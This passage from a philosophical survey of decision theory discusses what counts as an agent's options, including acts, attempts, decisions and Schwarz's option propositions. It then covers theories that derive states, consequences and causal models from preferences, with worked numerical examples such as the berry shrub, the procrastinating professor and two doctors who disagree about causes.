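Both formulas assign a value to any proposition. Hedden (2012), in *Consistency in Choice and Credence*, gives the example of the proposition that someone discovered a cure for cancer two weeks ago. That proposition has a very high expected utility, but it isn't the case that anyone ought now to make it true, because doing so isn't an option for anyone. So the theory also needs a list of options.

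Lewis proposed that an agent's options are the most detailed propositions it can make true at will. Schwarz, in *What are our options?*, objects that this definition is far too permissive. Given that Caesar crossed the Rubicon, anyone who raises a hand makes it true that they raise a hand *and* Caesar crossed the Rubicon. This longer proposition is more detailed, so the proposition that they raise a hand isn't an option by Lewis's definition.

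Extra detail about Caesar does no harm to anyone's decision, but other extra details can. Schwarz describes someone who comes across a blueberry shrub and considers trying a berry, but can't rule out that it is a tutsan, whose berries are poisonous. Suppose eating a blueberry is worth 5, eating a tutsan berry −100 and eating nothing 0, and the person's credence that these are tutsan berries is 0.2.

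- "Eat a berry from this shrub" is worth 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × (−100) = −16.
- "Eat a blueberry" is worth 5, because nobody who eats a blueberry has thereby eaten a tutsan berry.

The person can do both of these things, and would do both with the same movement of the hand. But if "eat a blueberry" is on the list, the theory recommends eating the berry even if the person is 99% sure that it is poisonous. The description includes a fact the person doesn't know, that the berry is a blueberry, and this removes the risk of poison from the calculation. Lewis's formula doesn't help, because supposing that the person eats a blueberry rules out poison just as learning it does.

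A description can also contain too little. "Eat something" doesn't settle whether the person eats a berry or a cracker from their bag.

Requiring that agents be certain they can do whatever is on their list removes the bad description in the walker's case, since the walker is not certain of being able to eat a blueberry, but it does not remove a similar one in Jackson's case. His doctor, Jill, is certain that she can cure her patient, because she knows that one of drugs B and C is a cure and that she can prescribe either. With the earlier utilities, "cure the patient" is worth 10, which beats the 7 she gets from drug A, but she doesn't know which prescription would cure the patient. Schwarz therefore considers a stricter condition, on which a proposition is an option only if the agent could become certain of it merely by deciding. This excludes "cure the patient", because Jill could not become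 certain that she was about to cure her patient merely by deciding to.

Few ordinary acts meet the stricter condition either. Someone who decides to raise an arm can't be completely certain that it will go up, because the muscles might have just stopped working. If "raise an arm" is on the list, the calculation leaves out this possibility, as it did the poison. Anyone who fears paralysis would then have a reason to raise an arm, since people with raised arms are seldom paralysed.

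### Acting, trying and failing to try

In *Rational Choice and Action Omnipotence*, Pollock (2002) argues that the standard theory only makes sense for acts that agents cannot fail to perform, and that no such acts exist. In one example, someone is choosing between going to a film and reading at home. The only way to the cinema is by bus, and there is a 50% chance of a bus strike. If the film is worth 10 and the book 6, going to the film has the higher expected utility, because the calculation covers only cases in which the person goes. But if waiting for a bus that never comes is worth 0, *trying* to go is worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5, which is less than 6, so the person should stay at home.

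This suggests replacing acts with attempts. Suppose you can get $10 for wiggling your left index finger in ten minutes, or $100 for wiggling the right one, which is currently paralysed. Trying to wiggle the right finger is the better choice if you have more than a 10% chance of succeeding. Replacing acts with attempts also solves the berry case, since someone can try to eat a blueberry and end up with something else.

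But Pollock thinks that people sometimes can't even try. Suppose he shows you a wooden block, throws it into an incinerator and asks you to paint it red. Nothing you could do would count as trying. Your belief that the block is gone stops you, and it would stop you even if he had only pretended to burn it. If the block really had burned but you thought it was sitting in front of some paint sprayers, you could try to paint it by pressing their switch. Since people decide before they act, they can never be quite sure that they will be able to try when the time comes. A general who plans to attack with a certain aeroplane has to consider that the enemy may destroy it first.

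It would be natural to multiply the value of trying by the probability of being able to try, but this gives wrong answers. Suppose you will get $10 whatever you do. Act A would bring you another $10, but there is only a 50% chance that you will be able to try it. Act B would certainly bring you another $1. Multiplying gives 0.5 × 20 = 10 for A and 11 for B, although A is obviously the better choice. The mistake is to discount the $10 that you will get in any case. Pollock therefore discounts only what the attempt adds:

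value of A = P(can try A) × [EV(try A) − EV(do nothing | can try A)]

Here EV is the expected value, calculated as usual. Act A now gets 0.5 × (20 − 10) = 5 and B gets 11 − 10 = 1. We have to calculate the value of doing nothing assuming that you can try the act, or the act would get credit for whatever makes it possible. For example, you can twirl a $20 note only if you have one, so without this assumption twirling would get credit for the $20 you already had.

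Pollock shows that ranking acts by this formula is the same as ranking *conditional policies* of the form "attempt this act if able to attempt it". The policy for A is worth 0.5 × 20 + 0.5 × 10 = 15 and the policy for B is worth 11, so they differ by the same 4 units. This explains why the formula works for an agent unsure of its abilities, since someone who adopts a policy and then finds that they can't try hasn't departed from it. The agent needs only a credence that it will be able to try and credences about what would happen if it did.

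Holguín and Lederman (2023) dispute part of this in *Trying without fail*. They think you can try to do something you are certain is impossible. You can try to move a brick wall by pushing as hard as you can, for exercise or to show its buyers how strong it is, and a teacher can try to trisect a 60° angle with a straightedge and compass to show a class that it doesn't work. People who say they can't try to make a rock levitate usually haven't thought of a way to try. If you ask them to lift it with their minds, they stare at it and scrunch up their faces. By the same reasoning, someone who believed the block had burned could still try to paint it, if a way of trying occurred to them.

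Their main claim is that trying to try to do something is just trying to do it. If so, nobody who tries to try can fail to try. They use "try" in an undemanding sense that requires no effort. They point out that it would be odd to say, "I didn't try to lift the rock with my mind, but I did try to try," since it is hard to imagine what could have stopped the speaker from trying.

Even if this is right, a person may still be unable to try. Holguín and Lederman give two examples. A malicious neuroscientist could implant a chip that would kill someone as soon as it detected them beginning a certain attempt. And nobody can try to prove that a particular number is prime if it has more digits than there are atoms in the universe, because nobody could hold the number in mind. For Pollock, an infallible act must always succeed when attempted, and it must be certain that the agent can attempt it. Trying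 seems to meet the first condition, which is more than Pollock allowed, but it fails the second. His formula corrects for failures of the second condition, so the success of trying does not refute it.

### Options as decisions

Hedden considers the decision that comes before the attempt. In his example, Jane is hiking and reaches a raging creek. She is able to ford it, and fording it would be the best of the things she can do. But the water is up to her thighs, and she seriously doubts that she would get across. It would not be irrational for her to turn back. Twin Jane, who has the same beliefs and desires, stands at another creek that she *can't* ford. If options were whatever an agent can in fact do, Jane ought to ford her creek and Twin Jane ought to go home, although neither could tell which position she was in.

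Hedden draws three requirements from such cases. An agent must be able to take each of its options, it must believe that it can, and agents with the same beliefs and desires must have the same options. He argues that only decisions satisfy all three. Jane's options are to decide to ford the creek, to decide to look for an easier crossing, and so on. Her doubts about getting across then reduce the expected utility of deciding to ford, as they should.

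He supports this with the philosopher Michael Bratman's view that people can decide to do anything except what they believe they would then fail to do. Suppose someone will pay you a large sum for deciding now to drink, in an hour's time, a toxin that would make you briefly ill. You get the money whether or not you drink. It seems that you can't win it, because you know that once you had it you would change your mind. If Bratman is right, what you can decide depends only on your beliefs. (Holguín and Lederman note that this makes deciding unlike trying. A person who wants the money can presumably try to decide to drink, and fail.)

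Evaluating decisions instead of acts changes some verdicts. Suppose staying at home on Sunday is worth 5 more to a churchgoer than going to church, but he believes that God punishes people who *decide* to skip church, and not those who oversleep. The punishment is worth −100. If he thinks that 98% of his absences would be due to oversleeping, staying at home is worth 5 − 0.02 × 100 = 3, compared with 0 for going. But deciding to stay at home is worth 5 − 100 = −95. Hedden thinks, plausibly, that an act can't be advisable if it looks good only on the assumption that the agent doesn't decide to do it.

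Pollock had rejected evaluating decisions for a related reason. Deciding to run for Congress might upset his wife even if the campaign itself would delight her, and he thought that this should not count against running. He also said that he might decide to go to the grocery store and never get round to it, but that this was irrelevant to whether he should go. This second claim is hard to reconcile with his bus strike example, because if a 50% chance that the buses won't run is relevant to the choice, a 50% chance of getting distracted ought to be too.

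In Hedden's example of Professor Procrastinate, a professor is invited to contribute to a prestigious book. Accepting and writing the article would be worth 10, declining 5, and accepting but not writing 0. Her credence that she would write the article if she accepted is 0.1. If "accept and write" is one of her options, she ought to take it. If she can only accept or decline, accepting has an expected value of 1, so she ought to decline. Whether she ought to accept therefore depends on how we divide up what she can do. Hedden holds that her options are only the decisions she can make now. Any decision that involves accepting will probably end with no article, so she ought to decide to decline.

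### Demons, angels and sudden death

External forces can prevent decisions as well as acts. Harry Frankfurt (1969) imagined someone who could detect what another person was about to decide and prevent it. Later writers usually make this observer a demon. If a demon is ready to strike you down as soon as you are about to decide to turn left, you can't decide to turn left, even if you have the same beliefs and desires as someone who can. This violates Hedden's third requirement. He replied that the demands of rationality don't apply to people whom demons disrupt in this way.

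Koon (2020), in *Options Must Be External*, finds this reply too generous. Suppose a gambler could invest his savings wisely, spend them on lottery tickets or jump into a woodchipper. A guardian angel would alter his brain if he were about to choose the woodchipper. He buys the lottery tickets, so the angel never intervenes. Her presence surely doesn't excuse him for wasting his money. Hedden later limited the excuse to people whose *best* apparent option is blocked. So Koon replaces the angel with an imp who would prevent the gambler only from investing. Choosing the woodchipper over the lottery tickets would still be a grave mistake.

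Koon's next argument doesn't depend on anyone interfering. Any person at any moment could have a duplicate in exactly the same mental state whom an unseen bus will kill a microsecond later. The duplicate has no time to decide anything, so if people have only the options they are able to take, she has no options. If people in the same mental state also always have the same options, nobody ever has any.

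The two requirements cannot both be kept, and Koon gives up the second. In his view, an option is a complete combination of the smallest movements, bodily or mental, that the agent can consciously control. These options depend partly on the outside world, and agents can be wrong about them. Koon acknowledges an awkward result. If the gambler freely buys lottery tickets, believing that he could have invested the money, then because of an imp he has never heard of, buying the tickets was his best real option, and he did what he ought to have done.

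For a belief-relative standard, it seems better to give up the first requirement, that of ability. If the gambler's options are the decisions he *believes* he can make, he chose badly, because he thought he could invest and bought lottery tickets anyway. The duplicate under the bus has the same options as anyone else in her state of mind, but she makes no choice, so there is nothing to criticize. Koon objects that without the requirement of ability, the theory would require people to do impossible things, such as cure cancer last Tuesday. It would require this only of someone who thought they could do it, and that person's mistake is in the belief, as it was for the cook with a theory about eggs and Tuesdays. SEU can judge the choices agents make by comparing them with the alternatives the agents thought they had.

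That still leaves agents who are unsure what their alternatives are. Someone may correctly believe that they can walk a tightrope across a canyon and still sensibly decline because they are not certain. Koon reports that Hedden eventually dropped the requirement of belief because of cases like this.

### Options without a description

Schwarz agrees with Hedden that what an agent chooses is something prior to the overt act, but doubts that anyone can describe it well enough. He uses Jeffrey's example of an experienced marksman who adjusts his stance to the wind and the quality of his rifle. The marksman is in effect choosing among thousands of slightly different tensions in his joints. The description "decide to hit the target" covers far too many of these, and he would not understand a list of exact tensions. The marksman might also be wrong about what he has decided, or about whether he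 has decided anything.

Jeffrey later suggested that an option might be an assignment of probabilities instead of a single proposition. Choosing to eat a berry would then mean choosing some probability of eating a blueberry, some of eating a tutsan berry and a small one of dropping it. Schwarz thinks this proposal is nearly right but that it leaves out where the probabilities come from.

His answer starts with a robot whose processor can send various signals to its motors. The designers give each signal a label, such as X, in the robot's database. The label is just something the robot can choose, and choosing it normally causes the signal. It doesn't mean "move left" or "send a current down the red wire". The robot has credences about what will follow if it chooses X. Suppose it gives a 10% chance to a glass wall on its left and, independently, a 20% chance to a slippery floor, on which the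 wheels grip half the time. Its credence that it will move left if it chooses X is then 0.9 × (0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5) = 0.81. If it sees someone mopping and raises its credence in a slippery floor to 0.6, the figure falls to 0.9 × (0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5) = 0.63. It can improve these estimates by choosing X and observing what happens.

Schwarz proposes modeling people in the same way, with a special *option proposition* for every state of mind that can set off a movement or a plan. The marksman can have thousands of these without having names for them. The walker by the shrub has one that will probably lead to eating a berry. It doesn't entail what kind of berry this is, so the calculation still includes the risk of poison. Choosing makes the agent certain of the option proposition, but this isn't certainty about the world, because the proposition doesn't describe any way the world might be.

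In practice, people can keep using ordinary descriptions. "Eat a berry from the shrub" leaves out the possibility of sudden paralysis, but including it would hardly ever change the decision. The proposal gives up part of what attracted Jeffrey to propositions, since the agent's options are no longer ordinary facts about nature, but it offers an explanation of why nobody should advise Jack to take the limousine. Schwarz would give the robot beliefs about the effects of its commands but none about their causes, so it could never choose a command merely because it was a sign of something good.

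Demons remain a difficulty. In *Objects of Choice*, Schwarz restricts the theory to agents who have full control over their decisions, and he worries about people who merely suspect that a demon would strike them down if they were about to decide to turn left. This seems to be a reason against turning left. But the demon strikes before the decision, so if they do decide to turn left, the probability of a strike is zero and the danger disappears from the formula, as the poison did. In *The Mystery of Agency*, he suggests that agents may as well take for granted that all their option propositions are available. An agent that doubted whether it could choose X would have to consider trying to choose X, but it could then doubt whether it was able to try, and this regress has to stop somewhere.

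### What the agent must know about its own acts

Suppose Jane is at the creek and has a credence of 0.6 that she can cross it. What she needs to be sure of depends on what we count as her options.

| Jane's options | What she must be sure of | What she can be unsure of |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary acts, such as fording the creek | That she can perform them; otherwise the calculation leaves out the risk of failing | What will follow once she has performed them |
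| Policies of trying if she can | Nothing about her abilities | Whether she will be able to try, and what will happen if she does |
| Decisions | Which decisions her own beliefs and desires leave open to her | Whether she will carry out a decision, and whether she will succeed |
| Combinations of small movements | Nothing, but she may be wrong about which options she has | Which movements she can make, and where they will get her |
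| Option propositions | That they are all available, and which one she has chosen | Everything else, including whether her legs will move |

If options are ordinary acts, the theory cannot take account of Jane's credence of 0.6 that she can ford the creek. "Ford the creek" includes getting across, so its expected utility is the same whether she is 60% or 6% sure that she can do it. The other views take account of her doubt about crossing, though if her options are small movements, doubts about those movements would also have no effect. For most decisions, treating her options as policies or as option propositions will lead to the same recommendation. Policies suit people who plan ahead, such as the general, who has to allow for losing the aeroplane. But they still require a description that the agent understands, which the marksman doesn't have.

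Option propositions require the least knowledge of the world. The agent only has to tell its options apart and have credences about what follows from each, and those credences can be extremely uninformative. For example, a newly switched-on robot that thinks all its commands are equally likely to have any given effect will assign them the same expected utility. It can therefore rationally choose any of them first, and then start to learn what they do.

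## Deriving states, consequences and causal beliefs from preferences

Schwarz's robot needs only labels for its commands, but its designers still have to decide what it can have credences about. Savage's theory likewise requires a list of states and consequences at the start, and Jeffrey's requires a list of propositions. Some theorists instead start from what an agent prefers to do and try to derive states, consequences or causal beliefs that would make sense of those preferences.

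### Choices as small programs

Blume, Easley and Halpern (2021), in *Constructive Decision Theory*, point out that people rarely meet decisions in Savage's form. Nobody gives an investor a list of states when she is deciding whether to buy shares or do nothing. Their theory therefore starts with two things she can put into words. *Primitive tests* are statements that are true or false, such as "the economy will be strong next year" or "the moon is in the seventh house", which she can combine with "and" and "not". *Primitive choices* are things to do, such as buying 100 shares.

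She can then build longer choices of the form "if t then a else b", where t is a test and a and b are choices. One example is "if the broker recommends the shares, buy them, else keep the cash". Since a and b can contain further tests, a choice is in effect a short computer program.

An *atom* is a full set of answers to the primitive tests. With n primitive tests there are 2ⁿ atoms, and every program assigns a primitive choice to each of them. A program resembles a Savage act, except that it specifies only what the agent does in each case, not what the agent gets. The investor can write out the whole program without any idea of what the shares will be worth.

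The main axiom is *cancellation*. It applies to two lists of programs of the same length that, in every atom, prescribe the same primitive choices the same number of times. If an agent likes each program on the first list, other than the last, at least as much as its counterpart on the second, then the agent must like the second list's last program at least as much as the first list's.

| | Program | Broker recommends | Broker doesn't |
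|---|---|---|---|
| First list | Follow the broker | Buy | Keep cash |
| | Defy the broker | Keep cash | Buy |
| Second list | Always keep cash | Keep cash | Keep cash |
| | Always buy | Buy | Buy |

In each of the last two columns, both lists contain "buy" once and "keep cash" once. So if the investor prefers following the broker to always keeping cash, she must prefer always buying to defying the broker. This is reasonable, because both comparisons depend only on whether she should buy when the broker recommends it. In this case, cancellation amounts to Savage's sure-thing principle.

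Cancellation also rules out circular preferences, and some others that are harder to spot. Suppose someone can choose one coin to receive in wet weather and one in dry, and each can be gold, silver or bronze. She prefers gold in the wet and silver in the dry to the reverse, and silver in the wet and bronze in the dry to the reverse. Having gold instead of silver therefore matters more to her in the wet than in the dry, and so does having silver instead of bronze. By cancellation, she can't then prefer bronze in the wet and gold in the dry to the reverse. Blume and colleagues give an example of this kind in which the preferences aren't circular and obey the sure-thing principle, but still violate cancellation.

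### Where the states and consequences come from

Blume and colleagues prove that if an agent can compare all the programs under consideration, its preferences obey cancellation exactly when they maximize expected utility for *some* states, consequences, credences and utilities. The atoms can serve as the states. The proof constructs the consequences, credences and utilities in three steps.

First, cancellation guarantees that we can assign a number to each pair of an atom and a primitive choice so that the agent ranks programs by their totals. Suppose the investor's numbers are those in the second column below. Following the broker then totals 5 + 2 = 7, always buying 6, always keeping cash 4, and defying the broker 3. Second, we treat each pair as a consequence, such as "having bought the shares when the broker recommended them". Third, we choose any nonzero credences for the atoms and divide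 each number by the credence in its atom to get a utility.

| Consequence | Number | Utility if credence in a recommendation is 0.5 | Utility if it is 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bought, recommended | 5 | 10 | 25 |
| Kept cash, recommended | 2 | 4 | 10 |
| Bought, not recommended | 1 | 2 | 1.25 |
| Kept cash, not recommended | 2 | 4 | 2.5 |

Either set of utilities reproduces the investor's ranking. With a credence of 0.2, for example, following the broker has an expected utility of 0.2 × 25 + 0.8 × 2.5 = 7, as before. We therefore cannot infer anything from her preferences about how likely she thinks a recommendation is.

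This trivially satisfies meaning (c), knowing what each act would yield in each state. The investor can't be wrong about what buying yields in a given state, because the consequence is that she bought in that state. But this doesn't help her decide whether to buy. She wants to know whether she will make money, and the theorem takes her preference as given. Blume and colleagues accept that describing her in terms of beliefs and desires is sensible here only if something outside the theory justifies the choice of consequences.

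Sometimes the justification is obvious, because the agent cares about money. Suppose an investor can have $50,000, nothing, or 100 shares of Alphabet, and ranks the shares between the two sums. She has no tests, so there is only one atom. If that were the only state, the shares would yield $50,000 for certain or nothing for certain, and she would be indifferent between them and one of the sums. So the theory gives her two states, one in which the shares yield $50,000 and one in which they yield nothing. If she can also rank lotteries, and is indifferent between the shares and a 30% chance of $50,000, her credence in the first state is 0.3.

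"Buy 100 shares" now has consequences, derived from the investor's preferences rather than from facts about Alphabet. She may not have words for the two states. A second investor with the same preferences might have the test "Alphabet is a good investment" and could discuss it with other people.

Two investors can also use different tests. One might judge shares by the ratio of their price to the company's earnings, and the other by astrology. They can trade without understanding each other's reasons, as long as both understand "buy 100 shares" and "sell 100 shares". To put them both into Savage's framework, we would need a common list of states that covered both company earnings and the position of the moon.

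Unlike Savage, Blume and colleagues let agents leave some choices unranked. Their theory uses several pairs of credences and utilities, and an agent ranks one program at least as high as another only if its expected utility is at least as high under every pair. In one version, the utilities are the same in every pair, and the states also specify how the agent would rank the options it has left unranked. An investor who decides between two funds can then update on that decision just as she would on news about the market.

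### One set of facts under two descriptions

Tests are sentences, and people can fail to notice that two sentences describe the same fact. Blume and colleagues apply this to a 1982 study by McNeil and others, in which people chose between surgery and radiation for lung cancer. One group learned how many patients out of 100 would be alive at each stage, and another learned how many would be dead.

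| | Surgery: alive | Surgery: dead | Radiation: alive | Radiation: dead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After treatment | 90 | 10 | 100 | 0 |
| After one year | 68 | 32 | 77 | 23 |
| After five years | 34 | 66 | 22 | 78 |

Only 18% of those who saw the survival figures preferred radiation, compared with 44% of those who saw the deaths.

In constructive decision theory, "68 of 100 surgical patients are alive after a year" and "32 of 100 surgical patients are dead after a year" can be separate primitive tests. There are then atoms in which one is true and the other false. Someone who doesn't rule these atoms out can prefer surgery given the first description and radiation given the second, and still obey cancellation. The agent's *theory*, the set of statements that it takes for granted, rules them out. If a patient's theory includes that everyone who isn't alive is dead, cancellation requires the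 same choice under both descriptions.

On this account, a patient who switches has a gap in their beliefs but still maximizes expected utility. That is possible, but the experiment is weak evidence for it. It compared two groups, so it doesn't show that any particular person would have switched. Most adults who read that 68 patients are alive could also say how many are dead. Perhaps the word "die" just draws attention to the ten people who don't survive the operation.

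The explanation fits another of their examples better. Benartzi and Thaler asked employees to divide their retirement savings between two funds. When fund A held stocks and fund B held bonds, many people split the money equally, which put 50% in stocks. When fund B instead held half stocks and half bonds, many again split it equally, which put 75% in stocks. Anyone who wanted to keep half their savings in stocks should have put everything in fund B, and people plausibly didn't notice this. The pattern persisted when the researchers described the possible returns without mentioning stocks or bonds, so confusion about those words probably wasn't the cause.

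So far, the agent can fail to connect two primitive tests but can't make mistakes about "and" and "not". Real people do make such mistakes. Suppose an employee may choose between two bonus schemes:

- The first pays if she meets both her sales target and her profit target, or if the company has a record year.
- The second pays unless she misses her sales target and there is no record year, or she misses her profit target and there is no record year.

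The schemes always pay in the same circumstances, but it takes some work to see this, and she might pay to have one instead of the other.

To allow for this, Blume and colleagues introduce *non-standard interpretations*, in which the truth of a long statement doesn't have to follow from the truth of its parts. In some of the employee's states, the first scheme pays and the second does not. Philosophers call such states "impossible possible worlds". The theorems still hold, provided the agent's choices involve only finitely many tests.

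This removes Savage's requirement that an agent be certain of every provable answer. The cook can now be unsure about a distant digit of π, and Simon's travelling salesman can be unsure which trip is shortest.

But an agent free to misunderstand any statement could also have states in which "it is raining" and "it is not raining" are both true. Whoever applies the theory has to decide how much logical consistency to require. The agent's choices must also still obey cancellation over these states, which seems a lot to ask of someone who is bad at logic. Blume and colleagues reply that the agent doesn't have to know about cancellation or try to obey it, because anyone who maximizes expected utility according to their own picture of the world will obey it automatically. This is true, but it gives no reason to expect people who are bad at logic to maximize expected utility.

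### Equations and interventions

The investor's tests describe the world she acts in but not what her acts would change. *Subjective Causality* (Halpern and Piermont, 2024) keeps the "if t then a else b" form and also derives the agent's beliefs about cause and effect.

They describe the world with variables. *Exogenous* variables get their values from outside the model. *Endogenous* variables depend on other variables through *structural equations*, one for each endogenous variable, which give their values. Which variables count as exogenous depends on who is choosing. The interest rate is endogenous for a central bank deciding whether to change it, but a firm deciding whether to borrow can treat it as exogenous.

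A primitive choice is now an *intervention*, written do[Y ← y], which sets an endogenous variable Y to the value y. To find its effects, we replace the equation for Y with Y = y and keep the other equations unchanged. Variables that depend on Y may then change, but the usual causes of Y do not.

Suppose two doctors, Ito and Novak, are treating the same patient, who worries and sleeps badly in busy weeks and does neither in quiet ones. There are three variables, each equal to 1 or 0: B for a busy week, W for worry and S for sleeplessness. B is exogenous. The doctors disagree about the other two:

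- Ito thinks that busy weeks cause worry and that worry causes sleeplessness, so W = B and S = W.
- Novak thinks that busy weeks cause sleeplessness and that sleeplessness causes worry, so S = B and W = S.

A calming pill sets W to 0 and a sleeping pill sets S to 0. The patient can take only one. Both doctors have a credence of 0.6 that next week will be busy. Both give a utility of 10 to a week with neither problem, 6 to one with only sleeplessness, 4 to one with only worry, and 0 to one with both.

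| Prescription | Expected utility for Ito | Expected utility for Novak |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4 | 4 |
| Sleeping pill | 6.4 | 10 |
| Calming pill | 10 | 7.6 |

Ito thinks that the calming pill would remove both problems, while the sleeping pill would leave the patient worried in a busy week, for an expected utility of 0.6 × 4 + 0.4 × 10 = 6.4. Novak thinks that the sleeping pill would remove both problems, while the calming pill would leave the patient awake, for 0.6 × 6 + 0.4 × 10 = 7.6. So Ito prescribes the calming pill and Novak the sleeping pill, although they have the same goals and expect exactly the same if they do nothing. They could watch the untreated patient for years without finding out who was right. (A busy week on either pill would surprise one of them, but how that doctor should then revise is a question about learning.)

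In general, the expected utility of an act A is

EU(A) = Σ꜀ P(c) · u(M(A, c))

where c runs over the *contexts*, the possible settings of the exogenous variables, P(c) is the agent's credence in c, and M(A, c) gives the values of all the variables after A in that context, according to the agent's causal model M. The contexts play the part of Savage's states and the final values that of his consequences. Nothing in the formula requires the equations to be true.

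### Reading a causal model off preferences

An observer could discover what the doctors believe by asking how much they would value giving both pills, if that were safe. Ito would be indifferent between the calming pill alone and both pills, because in her view the calming pill already ensures good sleep. Novak would prefer both, which he values at 10, to the calming pill alone, which he values at 7.6. Halpern and Piermont define causal belief in this way. In a given situation, an agent treats an intervention as leading to Z = z if it is indifferent between that intervention alone and the same intervention combined with setting Z to z.

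They need five axioms:

- *Cancellation* works as before, with interventions as the primitive choices.
- *Model uniqueness* allows at most one set of values in each context before the agent acts. Both doctors are sure that, untreated, a busy week brings worry and sleeplessness.
- *Definiteness* requires that, in the agent's view, every intervention leads to some value of each other variable.
- *Centeredness* requires that setting variables to the values they already have changes nothing else. In a quiet week, the sleeping pill makes no difference to either doctor's patient.
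- *Recursivity* rules out variables that influence each other in a circle.

An agent's preferences satisfy all five conditions if and only if some combination of a causal model, utilities and credences over contexts represents them. The preferences determine the model only if the agent cares enough about the variables. If Ito didn't mind whether the patient slept, she would be indifferent to adding the sleeping pill whatever she thought it did. For contexts the agent considers possible, the model is unique if and only if the indifference test gives exactly one value for every other variable under each intervention.

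Even then, the credences aren't unique. Utility may depend on the context, so an observer can't distinguish Ito from a doctor who thinks busy weeks less likely but cares proportionately more about what happens in them. Savage's method likewise couldn't distinguish the two cooks who cared differently about breakfast.

The axioms also exclude a sensible third doctor, who gives a credence of 0.5 to each colleague's model. Weighting their figures equally, she values the calming pill at (10 + 7.6)/2 = 8.8 and the sleeping pill at 8.2, so she should prescribe the calming pill. But in a busy week she values the calming pill at 8, or at 10 with good sleep and 6 with bad sleep. Her preferences violate definiteness because she isn't indifferent to adding good sleep or to adding bad sleep.

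The context can represent some doubts of this sort. A doctor who is unsure whether worry disturbs this patient's sleep can add an exogenous variable for whether it does. The third doctor can't do the same, because she is unsure which way the influence runs, and a model that allowed for both directions would violate recursivity. Lewis's formula still applies to her, since each colleague's model can supply some of her dependency hypotheses. So an agent can maximize expected utility without being certain of any causal model, although Halpern and Piermont's theorem doesn't cover every such agent. The theorem also covers only single decisions, and they leave plans with several steps to later work.

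### Dropping states but keeping consequences

Others have kept a fixed list of consequences and done without states. Gilboa and Schmeidler (2004), in *Subjective Distributions*, consider an agent who picks one of several urns and gets a prize that depends on the colour of the ball drawn from it. A state has to specify which colour every urn would yield, so five urns and four colours give 4⁵ = 1,024 states, which require 1,023 separate credences. But to compute expected utilities, the agent needs only its credence in each colour for each urn, which takes 5 × 3 = 15 numbers.

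Gilboa and Schmeidler derive these smaller sets of credences from how the agent would rank the urns under every possible assignment of payoffs to colours. The agent compares only urns it could actually choose, but it has to imagine many different payoffs. Gilboa and Schmeidler acknowledge that this doesn't suit a consequence like death, whose value we can't set arbitrarily.

Very different credences can also fit the same rankings. Suppose an agent thinks that a draw from one urn has a 60% chance of being red and a draw from a second urn has a 40% chance, with blue otherwise. Whatever prizes are attached to the colours, this agent ranks the urns in the same order as one who is certain of red from the first and blue from the second. Gilboa and Schmeidler get unique credences by choosing the most extreme ones that fit the rankings, which in this case are the certain ones.

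*Subjective Expected Utility Theory without States of the World* (Karni 2005) also does without states, and *A Theory of Bayesian Decision Making* (Karni 2008) extends the theory. In this theory, an agent chooses an action, such as a diet, together with a bet, such as an insurance policy. The bet pays according to an *effect*, such as whether the agent has a heart attack, and the action can change how likely the effect is.

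For example, suppose someone has credence 0.3 that eating as usual would lead to a heart attack and credence 0.1 that dieting would. A heart attack would lower their utility by 20 units, and the unpleasantness of the diet would lower it by 3. The expected loss is 0.1 × 20 + 3 = 5 with the diet and 0.3 × 20 = 6 without it, so the person should diet. If insurance reduces the loss from a heart attack to 10 units, the expected losses are 4 with the diet and 3 without it, so the person should skip the diet. As in Jeffrey's theory, credences about what each action would lead to are enough.

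To separate credences from utilities, Karni looks for an insurance policy that would leave the person equally well off with or without a heart attack. Under such a policy, the diet's effect on health no longer matters, so news about the person's cholesterol should not change how strongly they prefer one diet to another. An observer could therefore, at least in principle, identify the policy from the person's choices. The policy serves the same purpose as Savage's constant acts, but an insurer might really sell it. Such a policy may not exist for effects as bad as death, because perhaps no payment would be large enough. The method also yields unique credences only if the agent's actions can change how likely the effects are, as they can with heart attacks but not with whether the cook's egg is already rotten.

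### What the derivations take for granted

All these theories require a vocabulary of tests or variables. If none of a cook's tests or variables concerns salmonella, they can't distinguish the states in which the omelette makes people ill. The example of the investor with no word for a good investment shows that preferences can reveal a distinction the agent can't express, but somebody still had to supply "buy 100 shares" and the two sums of money. Blume and colleagues distinguish acquiring a new test from learning whether an old one is true, and leave the acquisition of new tests for future work.

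They also need preferences, often a very large number of them. In the doctors' problem, the three variables have eight possible settings, and there are nine interventions, including doing nothing and making the patient worry. A program assigns one intervention to each setting, so there are 9⁸ = 43,046,721 programs to rank. The doctors think only two of the settings are possible, and there are only 81 ways to assign interventions to those two, but an observer wouldn't know in advance which two they were. Blume and colleagues' first theorem can work with only the few choices someone actually faces, but it then leaves the credences almost entirely undetermined.

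Other theories of subjective causation make different trade-offs. *Causality* (Schenone, 2018) adds axioms to a framework like Savage's and derives a unique *causal graph*, a diagram with arrows from causes to effects. *Subjective Causality in Choice* (Ellis and Thysen, 2021) uses only the actions an agent chooses after seeing a dataset. A survey of the field, *Mental Models of Causal Structure in Economics and Psychology* (Ambuehl, Bhui and Thysen, 2026), concludes that Schenone's method and Halpern and Piermont's would need an impractically large number of choices. Ellis and Thysen's method needs fewer choices, but assumes that people make no mistakes when they fit their causal model to the data.

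Asking people what they think would happen is easier. Ambuehl and colleagues describe an experiment by Ambuehl and Huang in which people spent 100 rounds with a system of three variables, then estimated the probability of each result of each intervention. The researchers compared these estimates with weighted averages of causal graphs, which allows for people like the third doctor. The estimates were about three times closer to the best-fitting average than to a random benchmark, though much of the variation remained unexplained. The estimates also predicted people's choices well. When the same people drew their causal beliefs as diagrams, the drawings predicted neither their choices nor their estimates.

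## Whether a belief-relative standard can be tested

The cook who thinks that eggs can't go bad on a Tuesday chooses rationally by the belief-relative standard, and a similar explanation would make almost anything else the cook did rational too. If the cook threw away six fresh eggs, perhaps the cook thought they were poisoned or wanted to hear them break. This suggests that the standard is empty, because if an agent may believe and want anything, some combination of belief and goal will make any choice rational.

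Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, point out an easy way to build such combinations. If we let an agent's utilities depend on the evidence it has seen, we can assign a utility of 1 to whatever it does on that evidence and 0 to every alternative. Any record of choices, however chaotic, then maximizes expected utility, and the agent doesn't need beliefs about the world. So the objection is correct if we may attribute any beliefs and goals to an agent. What the theory excludes depends on which limits we set on these attributions, and on whether we have some independent reason for those limits.

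### What the axioms exclude

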